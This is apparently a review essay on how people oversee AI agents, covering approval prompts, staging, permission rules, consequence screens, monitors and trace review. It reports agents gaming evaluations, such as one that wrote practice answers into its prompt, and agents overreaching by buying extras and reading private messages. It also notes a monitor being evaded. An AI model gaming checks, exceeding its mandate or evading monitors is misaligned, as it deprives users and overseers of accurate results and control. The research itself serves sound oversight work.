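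This solves the main problem with asking in advance, because Maya judges actual changes instead of tool names. It also replaces several interruptions with one. But GitLab describes it as a long-term idea, not a near-term plan, and according to the proposal, AI produced the list of engineering work it would need. Two items on that list are especially difficult.

The data can change between the run and the review. If Maya opens the page after lunch, a colleague may have edited the same file. GitLab would detect such conflicts and show them to her, but not every change matters. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to put a dataset into use because it has passed validation. The dataset gets a new version number if someone then updates the audit record, which leaves the plan safe, or if the dataset fails a later validation, which makes the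 plan unsafe. A system that only compares version numbers would stop the agent in both cases. This would protect Maya but also show her many harmless conflicts, which she might learn to dismiss.

The other is partial approval. If Maya rejects the new issue but approves a comment that links to it, the link will be broken. Three changes that she can approve or reject separately give 2³ = 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. The agent has worked through only the combination in which she approves every change. GitLab recognises that the system would have to know which changes depend on others. For code, the system could also rerun the tests on whatever she selects, but comments and issues have no such tests.

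Checking only at the end can also waste work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a single confirmation at the end as the dominant approach in current agents, which usually make real changes instead of staging them. According to Salerno and colleagues, the study's 48 participants preferred to confirm at points along the way. If an agent misunderstands the bug at the second of 20 steps, the remaining 18 are probably useless. Staging makes that mistake harmless, but Maya still loses the time.

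### What a copy can't capture

GitLab can hold back its own notifications because it controls them, but nobody can reliably take back an email once it has reached another company's server. The system in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes local changes in a copy that it can discard, and holds messages and requests to other services in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. After it releases them, it can only keep a record and try to make up for any harm.

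Checking an agent's steps together can catch problems that separate prompts miss. In one example from Chen's team, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to the team. Each step looks reasonable, but the message could leak the key. The researchers tested 45 tasks with this kind of risk. Cordon stopped all 45 before the harm became final, while versions of existing defences stopped 14.

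An outbox works for a message that ends a task, but not for one whose reply the agent needs. Suppose the sales manager's agent emails a hotel to ask whether she can check in after midnight. The hotel can't answer while the email sits in the outbox, so the agent has to guess the answer if it continues. Staging a payment has a similar limit, because the overseer can see the amount and the recipient but not whether the bank will accept the payment.

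Reading can be irreversible too, because discarding an agent's changes doesn't undo the exposure of a password it has read. Secret leaks made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the study behind YoloFS, which is why YoloFS can ask the user before an agent opens a sensitive file.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Rollback of outside effects, such as payments, is even rarer. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or costs too much. This definition is sensible for an overseer because a shop that refunds 10,000 mistaken charges may still lose the customers.

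### Prompts that people dismiss

Even with staging, agents would have to ask before irreversible actions, so it matters how people treat the approval prompts they already get. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. A single coding task can trigger dozens of these prompts.

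Many people switch approval prompts off. User review played a part in 105 of the YoloFS study's 290 reports, mostly through automatic approval (80 reports) and less often through uninformative prompts (31). A typical uninformative prompt asks for permission to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. These figures can't show how common automatic approval is or how often it causes trouble, because people whose agents behave well have nothing to report.

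Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, asked 16 people about their habits before an experiment. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The answer options for the question about "Always Allow" ranged from "never" to "always", so some of the 13 may do this only sometimes. The sample is small, and people may not describe their own habits accurately.

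The experiment tested ConLeash, a system that replaces the all-or-nothing "Always Allow" with narrower choices. When an agent tries to search for a price list, the user can allow searches in one file or in the whole sales folder, and a new prompt appears if the agent searches elsewhere. Participants chose "Always Allow" in 13% of their decisions with ordinary prompts and a limited version of it in 46% with ConLeash. Those limited permissions let 42% of the agent's actions proceed without a new prompt.

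Participants also found it easier to decide quickly with ConLeash, although its prompts offered more options. Extra options may be less of a burden when one of them matches what the person already wants. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. Li and colleagues measured which permissions people gave, but not how many harmful actions they stopped.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

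Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also knew they were in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. But even the early figure of 17% is very low for commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

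### Rules that put off the decision

People might do better if they set rules in advance, when they aren't in a hurry. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Yan preregistered the main analyses, publicly fixing them before collecting the data.

Every participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned task required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach).

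One group approved or refused each action. For another, an AI model let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants began by setting four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
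|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People completed 94% of the required actions when they approved each one and 97% with automated review, and Yan reports that completion was also high with user-written rules. But the rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

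The user-written rules failed largely because participants set most of them (114 of 140) to "ask", then approved 67% of the overreach they were prompted about. Participants who had to approve each action approved only 40% of it. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under user-written rules.

At most, part of the difference could be due to the rule-writers using "never" to remove the worst actions, leaving only acceptable ones to approve. Even counting everything that "never" blocked, 60% of all overreach in their group went ahead. Writing rules may have made them feel safe enough to approve more, though the experiment can't confirm this.

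Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Some travellers would want the $12 insurance the agent offered to buy, and most people in every group let it phone the airport. People going against their own earlier answers is a clearer sign of trouble. In 56 cases, a rule-writer had said before the task that the assistant should never take that kind of action, but then chose "ask" as the rule. When the prompt appeared, they approved 24 of the 56. This was a simulation, though, and people might be more careful with their own money and messages.

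The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time. After adjustment, they saved 13 seconds compared with approving each action, but the confidence interval ran from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan's figures imply that writing the rules took about 31 seconds per person. People do that only once, so the savings would probably grow over several days.

### When a useful preview goes unread

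In Yan's study, participants with automated review saw ten prompts instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of eight, but they blocked slightly less overreach than people who approved everything themselves. This doesn't fit the idea that people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, since testers in Anthropic's experiment did worst after 50.

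The cost of frequency is easier to see with some numbers. Suppose one prompt in 200 is for a command that would do $1,000 of damage. If an overseer catches 17% of these, as Anthropic's testers did early on, the average prompt prevents damage worth

$$\frac{1}{200} \times 0.17 \times 1000 = 0.85$$

dollars. If she catches 5%, it prevents only $0.25. If each prompt takes 50 cents' worth of attention, the same prompt is worth showing at the start of a session but not after 50 others. A better preview might raise both catch rates, but only if she still reads it. An unnecessary preview can therefore cost more than the time it takes to read, because it may also make her less likely to read the next one.

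Microsoft's *Pattern 16A*, a guideline for designers of AI products, recommends describing or simulating consequences when the stakes are high or the user can't easily undo the action. It reserves prompts that stop everything for very severe consequences and suggests quieter signals for less severe ones. The approval system GitLab released in beta is less selective. By default, agents can read freely but must ask before every write or deletion, so adding a comment interrupts the user just as much as deleting something.

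Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. This warning applies to designs that stop asking about whatever people keep approving. For example, a system that learned from the approvals Anthropic's testers gave after their 50th prompt would wrongly conclude that they wanted to run dangerous commands.

Staging is a better way to ask less often, because changes that the user can still discard don't each need a prompt. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. However, people could approve the final list of changes without reading it. Anthropic's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which may mean they look more closely at one large decision than at many small ones. But they may also reject a plan just because they want something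 different, and a plan is usually much shorter than a list of everything an agent changed. To find out how well people review staged work, researchers could hide a few harmful changes in lists of different lengths and count how many people catch.

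## An approval screen that states the consequence

An overseer can read every approval prompt carefully and still approve something she has forbidden, because each prompt covers one step and the harm may depend on several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, gives an example involving an invoice. An agent builds a file from data the user said it must never share. Several steps later, it asks to send that file to a recipient the user has already approved, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

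To catch the problem, the overseer has to connect her restriction with the source of the file's contents and the file's destination. An ordinary prompt shows her only the destination.

Describing the pending action clearly isn't enough either. Every prompt in Yan's experiment stated in plain language the data, recipient or amount involved, and people still approved much of the overreach.

Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that connects the facts for the overseer. In November 2026 they published an experiment comparing it with three simpler screens.

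### Four screens for the same request

The first screen was a standard short prompt. The second showed the exact action the agent was about to take. The third gave the full log of what the agent had done, in time order. The fourth combined the facts in the log into one statement of the pending action's consequence.

In the invoice case, someone reading the log has to notice the step where the agent opened the restricted data, trace that data into the file, and remember the restriction when she reaches the request to send. A consequence statement would read something like "Sending this file would share data you said must stay private." It would include no recommendation to approve or refuse.

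The researchers based this screen on four design principles. It restates what the user asked for and ruled out, so she doesn't have to remember it. It ties her approval to one exact action, so approving one file doesn't authorise the agent to send another. It shows the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. It links every claim to evidence she can inspect.

The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media communities. Twenty people used each screen, and each person made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe, so each screen was used for 120 decisions on unsafe requests and 120 on legitimate ones.

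| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Each screen led to fewer unsafe approvals than the one before it. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests each time, but that drop was much smaller. Across both kinds of request, people decided correctly about 68% of the time with the short prompt and 81% with the consequence statement, compared with 50% if they had approved everything.

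### Adding facts and organising them

A designer can improve a screen by adding facts or by organising the ones already there. In a supermarket experiment reported in *The Value of Unit Price Information* (1977), shoppers spent 1% less when the store posted unit prices on separate shelf tags, and 3% less when it also displayed them on an organised list. Shoppers could have compared the tags themselves, but with the list they didn't have to walk along the shelf and remember the numbers.

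The last two screens in the approval experiment, the log and the consequence statement, allow a similar comparison. They contain the same facts, so a difference in results between them should come from how each screen presents those facts. Comparing the short prompt, the exact action and the log can't show whether organisation matters, because those screens differ in how much information they give the overseer.

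Most of the improvement came from adding facts. People approved 66 of the 120 unsafe requests with the short prompt, 39 with the log and 29 with the consequence statement. The log alone therefore accounted for 27 of the 37 fewer unsafe approvals. People seem to have used what they read in the log rather than simply becoming more suspicious, because they refused only five more legitimate requests than with the short prompt.

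The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower among people who saw the statement than among people who saw the log. The 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, which means that, given the data and the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies in that range. The statement could therefore reduce unsafe approvals substantially or increase them slightly.

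Across most of that range, the statement reduces unsafe approvals. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, the chance that it reduces them at all is roughly 91%. That would be a reasonable basis for trying the screen in a larger experiment, but not for telling designers that it works.

The range is so wide because only 20 people used each screen. If each person faced six unsafe requests, someone who approved everything would add about four more unsafe approvals than the average person with the log. Two or three such people in the log group by chance could account for the whole difference of ten. The gap between the short prompt and the log is almost three times as large, so chance is less likely to explain it.

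People who saw the statement also understood the requests better than people who saw the log, and they typically decided 5.4 seconds faster, though the statement still took twice as long as the short prompt. They rated the workload only 1.3 points lower than people who saw the log did, and both groups found the task much more demanding than people with the short prompt did.

*Evidence-based teaching*, a review of research on learning, also suggests that organisation helps. It reports that people learn more when related text and pictures appear together, with a fairly large average effect of 0.63. It adds that such benefits appear mainly in people with little prior knowledge, so an engineer who reads logs every day might gain less from a consequence statement than a manager who rarely sees a log.

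*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested how the organisation of agents' records affects people's speed and accuracy in answering questions about what the agents had done. Eight people used a new interface for one record and an existing dashboard for another. Both interfaces gave the same categories of information. People averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% accuracy with the new interface, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One participant scored 50% with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard's average would have been about 84%.

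These gains are large, but participants knew what they were looking for and got guidance on where to find it. The biggest time savings were on questions about the files an agent had produced and how it had spent its time. An overseer reviewing the invoice request has a harder job because nobody has told her to ask where the file's contents came from. An interface that makes facts easy to look up helps her only after she has thought of that question, whereas a consequence statement is supposed to prompt her to ask it.

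### Violations that depend on several steps

The statement showed no benefit when the connection was long and hard to follow, which is where it should be most useful. Some unsafe requests depended on several intermediate steps. For example, an agent might put restricted data into one file, use that file to make another, and then ask to send the second. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement.

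Hossain and colleagues think one statement may be too compressed for these cases. They suggest adding a small diagram of how the data moved, or a step-by-step derivation of the consequence. Either addition would bring back some of the reading the statement was meant to save.

The totals could also mean that people did unexpectedly well with the log on unsafe requests that depended on several steps, rather than poorly with the statement. With the statement, they approved 23% of these requests and 24% of the other unsafe ones. With the log, they approved 23% and 36%. A long chain may leave more suspicious steps in the log for a reader to notice. The result with the log may also be chance, since two more approvals out of 30 would have raised the rate by almost seven points.

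### When the statement is wrong

Participants saw only correct consequence statements. In real use, software would have to work out the consequence, and the overseer would depend on the software's answer. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and compares the result with the user's restrictions. They tested it separately, without participants.

The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. On 120 harmless requests, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. The software, too, had more trouble with long chains, catching 95% of the violations that were recognisable from a single step but 86% of those that built up over several.

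The monitor needed all of its parts. The complete version caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps. It caught only 48 when it couldn't trace which data went into which file. Without the comparison with the user's restrictions, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for reminding the user of her own rule. The full monitor caught 51 when records of the agent's actions were incomplete, which is a concern because many real tools don't keep complete records.

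These misses could cancel the statement's advantage. If overseers approved 24.2% of the violations the monitor flags, as participants did, and all of those it misses, they would approve about 32% overall, almost the same rate as people who read the log. Assuming they would approve every unflagged violation is pessimistic, since some would refuse anyway and an "unknown" could make them more cautious. But a missing warning may well reassure people, and an overseer who no longer reads the log has little chance of finding what the monitor missed.

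An incorrect statement of the consequence could be worse than none. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, where 162 people checked an AI's answers about science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a different AI's explanation of whether the answer was right. The researchers asked the explaining AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but it sometimes refused and explained the error instead.

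| Help with checking | Time per correct judgement | Right overall | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is an added calculation from the averages. People with the AI explanation caught only about half as many wrong answers as the others, but they accepted nearly all the correct ones, so overall accuracy was similar in all three groups.

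This supports Hossain's decision to leave out a recommendation. The selected paragraphs saved time without telling people what to conclude, and people who used them stayed critical. But a consequence statement falls between the paragraphs and the explanation. Most people would take "This would share data you said must stay private" as a reason to refuse, even though it isn't formally a verdict. If the monitor wrongly reported that a file contained no restricted data, they would probably take that as a reason to approve.

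People in the explanation group also couldn't open the article to check what the AI told them. An approval screen with links to its evidence would let supervisors check, but the links need to make checking quick. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. When the researchers made checking much easier, overreliance fell. For the invoice, a link should therefore open the step where the agent copied the restricted data, not the top of a 40-step log.

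Links don't help when the monitor misses a violation, because there is no claim to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also found that clear displays can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Hossain and colleagues recommend a follow-up experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements, and it should probably come before anyone relies on such a screen.

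### Letting the monitor block the action

If the monitor can recognise most violations, it could block them without asking anyone. The researchers tested this with two agents based on small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Without blocking, the agents carried out unsafe actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs designed to cause them. When the system blocked everything the monitor flagged or couldn't classify, those counts fell to 6 and 7, but each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

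Automatic blocking seems to do better than people using the best screen. Participants approved 24% of unsafe requests even when they saw a correct statement of the consequence, and they refused 14% of legitimate ones. In the separate test, the monitor missed about 11% of violations, and it flagged or couldn't classify about 6% of harmless requests. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is only rough, but it raises the question of what the overseer adds.

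She may have information that the monitor lacks. For example, the user who restricted the data may since have agreed to share it with this recipient, or may have meant the rule to cover only one project. Hossain and colleagues would let the software block clear violations and send only the unknown cases to a person, stating what evidence is missing. In their test of the monitor, eight of 240 requests would have gone to a person.

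That number depends on good records. When the records were incomplete and the system blocked every unknown case, the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. Sending those cases to an overseer would let the agent finish some of the blocked tasks, but it would also bring back many of the prompts that the monitor was supposed to replace. The overseer would also have to decide without the evidence that the monitor lacked.

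The 120 violations used to test the monitor were five scripted variants of each of 24 templates, so they are less varied than 120 separate situations would be. The monitor caught 69 of the 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 60 when the researchers used a fixed strategy to evade it. An attacker who could keep adapting might evade it more often.

### When violations are rare

Half of the requests in the approval experiment were unsafe, which is far more than most overseers would ever see. This makes the consequence statement look cheaper than it would be in practice. Compared with the short prompt, it took 16.9 seconds longer and prevented 30.8 more approvals for every 100 unsafe requests. If only one request in 200 is unsafe, the extra reading time for each unsafe approval it prevents is about

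$$\frac{200 \times 16.9}{0.308} \approx 11{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or three hours. This treats the median times as averages, so it is only a rough estimate. With half of the requests unsafe, the same calculation gives less than two minutes. Three hours is a good price for stopping a leak of customer data, but a bad one for stopping a duplicate calendar entry. Overseers would also refuse about 38 more legitimate requests for each extra violation they stopped, if they behaved as the volunteers did.

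They probably wouldn't behave in quite the same way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as tumours or weapons. Studies in this field have found that people miss about 10% of targets when they are common and 30–40% or more when they are rare. The meta-analysis found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other things. Instead, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there when targets were rare.

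Overseers who rarely meet a violation might likewise approve more of everything. They would then refuse fewer legitimate requests than the volunteers did but let more violations through, even before approval fatigue set in. The shift may be smaller for them than in the laboratory, because Caruso and colleagues found it was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, which overseers seldom do. A written statement that an action breaks the user's own rule should also be harder to miss than a faint shape on an X-ray. An experiment could test this by giving people hundreds of requests with only a few violations.

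### One consequence at a time

Participants could only approve or refuse a single action, not compare several, so the experiment tests just one part of a preview, which is whether people understand a consequence that the screen states. That consequence came from tracing what the agent had already done, which is easier to check than a forecast of whether a train will run.

With the invoice, refusing prevents the leak but leaves the recipient without the file. A fuller preview could give the overseer three options, which are to send a version without the restricted data, ask the user for an exception, or cancel the task. Reading three consequence statements would take about 100 seconds if reading times added up. The overseer would still have to weigh, say, a privacy breach against a late payment.

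## Reviewing what a computer-using agent did

The consequence statement spared overseers from piecing together an agent's log. Most overseers still have to do that, often after the agent has finished. They get a trace, a record of the agent's steps and stated reasons, and must decide whether to accept the result. Researchers have tested how well people find errors this way. Traces describe past actions, so these tests apply to previews only by analogy, though parts of the analogy are close.

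### Errors missed with the standard trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and her colleagues, describes three studies from February 2026. Grunde-McLaughlin later led the *Agentic Path Maps* experiment. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about AI agents. The agent operated a web browser through an interface called Magentic-UI. Its trace described every action in words, with summaries and screenshots.

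In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a cooking site's tuna appetizers. The third task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, and ten of twelve attempts gave a wrong answer.

The aquarium errors were small and easy to miss. The most common, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the ticket price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. If the estimate is $5 too low, the family's calculated savings over four visits are $20 too low. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices, and only two participants noticed.

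Noticing a problem didn't always lead to a correction. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Another got five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough, which seems reasonable for a list of recipes. The error counts depend on the agent's skill as well as the person's, so they don't measure the share of errors that people caught.

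### Three ways to summarise a run

Participants had found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. The specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, then the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests.

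The researchers made all three summaries by hand. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could still open the full trace.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

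The specification did best but took over two minutes longer. The gap between 39% and 65% is six judgements out of 23, and each summary came with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones.

On average, participants liked the specification most and the full trace least. But participants who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace first. Some found the specification hard to follow because it separated the requirements from the steps meant to meet them.

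### Why a sensible process misleads

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was right.

An agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a wrong answer. The right way to solve the aquarium problem is to look up both prices, multiply by the number of visits and subtract. A flowchart of those steps looks the same if the agent guesses one of the prices.

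A sensible-looking process can be weak evidence that an agent's answer is right. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and that its process looks sensible for all 60 right answers and 30 of the 40 wrong ones. An overseer who accepts every answer with a sensible-looking process accepts 90, of which 67% are right, only slightly more than the 60% if she accepted everything. If she instead checks a specific detail, such as whether each price appears on the official website, and all the right answers but only ten of the wrong ones pass, she accepts 70 answers, of which 86% are right.

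Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took a similar shortcut by trusting an agent's plan. One also gained confidence when two different agents gave similar results. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from a good plan, and two agents can make the same mistake.

### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin's team linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement took people to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant it hadn't, and a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong.

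The researchers reported effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d*, the measure in the choice overload meta-analysis, with a correction for small samples. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the standard trace and 230 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, and there were 26 such judgements, so

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4 \times (26-2) - 1}\right) \times \frac{229.6 - 270.8}{61.7} \approx -0.65$$

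The minus sign means less time, and 0.5 counts as a medium effect.

| | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new interface helped people find errors sooner, but it didn't help them find more. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected when using the standard trace.

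The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people's confidence averaged 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so their confidence no longer warned them to look again.

The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers based the display on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded meeting it.

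With only 12 participants, none of these estimates is precise. The interval for speed is consistent with no effect, and the one for accuracy runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and it is based on 22 missed errors that the calculation treats as independent, although some came from the same person. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. The study is a good reason to measure confidence separately from accuracy, but it doesn't establish that better-organised traces make people overconfident.

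Zhao and colleagues tested an interface called AgentGUI with eight people, who became more accurate and 38% faster when using it. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. But the study tested their comprehension, not their ability to judge the agent's work.

In one run from that study, the agent had to write a general prompt for answering medical questions, but it broke its instructions by writing the answers to its practice questions into the prompt. With this prompt, it got all the practice questions right but only 42% of the test questions. Someone could look up both scores quickly and still not realise that the agent had cheated.

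### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

Overseers can also watch an agent while it works, so they can try to stop it before it does harm. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices against their own interests. On one site, the box for agreeing to share personal data was already ticked.

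The study used 16 tasks, each with a different dark pattern. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing the other eight. They approved its actions by letting the video play and objected by skipping the task.

In Tang and colleagues' figures, people avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks. In four tasks everyone avoided it both ways, and in two people did worse when supervising, though one of those declines came from a single person. Tang and colleagues nonetheless write that supervision helped in 14 tasks. The largest gain was for the ticked box, which 33% of people avoided when working alone and 80% when supervising.

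Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Participants could succeed in those 11 tasks by letting the video play. In the other five, supervisors avoided the dark pattern only about 54% of the time, though this was still better than the 33% for people working alone. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison with a similar result, in which the oversight strategy affected how often users faced problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

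Supervisors also tended to look only at what the agent was doing. Several looked at the product it had selected and ignored the others. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, but later went back to the website and realised they might be too small. Participants said they hadn't noticed a dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. The difference is small, and supervisors have less reason to notice a dark pattern when the agent avoids it.

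The split screen added to participants' workload. One panel described the agent's plan in words and the other showed its actions. Eight participants said they kept switching between the two, and they often missed an action because the page changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues relied on interviews and didn't measure workload with the NASA-TLX, so it is unclear how much the split screen added.

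### Where checking breaks down

The studies so far counted missed errors but didn't follow how people missed them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 study of 36 people who asked an agent to write short Python programs. In each of two rounds, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed an automatic check, and one with a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. One recording was unusable, which left 71 cases of silent defects.

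| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the automatic check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages, which makes 28 out of 71, or 39%.

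Few people skipped checking altogether. The most common failure was checking the wrong thing. In 23 cases, people ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

One program, for instance, had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this error. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the program would return $50 instead of zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could go wrong with refunds in particular.

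Evidence of a defect didn't always lead people to fix it. In five cases they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

People fixed 51% of the defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. The clearest change was in how often they recognised a defect when their own results contained evidence of it, which rose from 11 of 15 cases to 19 of 20. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the increases in recognising and fixing defects were statistically reliable, but the increase in testing relevant risks was not.

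Between the rounds, participants saw which of their first three programs were wrong. One said they checked more thoroughly after failing a task they had felt sure about. But everyone got this feedback, so practice alone might explain the improvement.

People's average confidence across all the tasks with silent defects barely changed after the feedback, falling from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place. Time was more informative, at 10.8 minutes for defects they fixed and 5.8 for those they didn't, though some of the extra time was probably spent on the repairs.

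A visible failure may also make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the finding needs testing with more people. If it is confirmed, one successful action may be enough for an overseer to relax again.

Some defects were also much harder to find than others. People fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of their defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowledge of the subject may therefore matter more for an overseer than familiarity with the agent.

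### What carries over to previews

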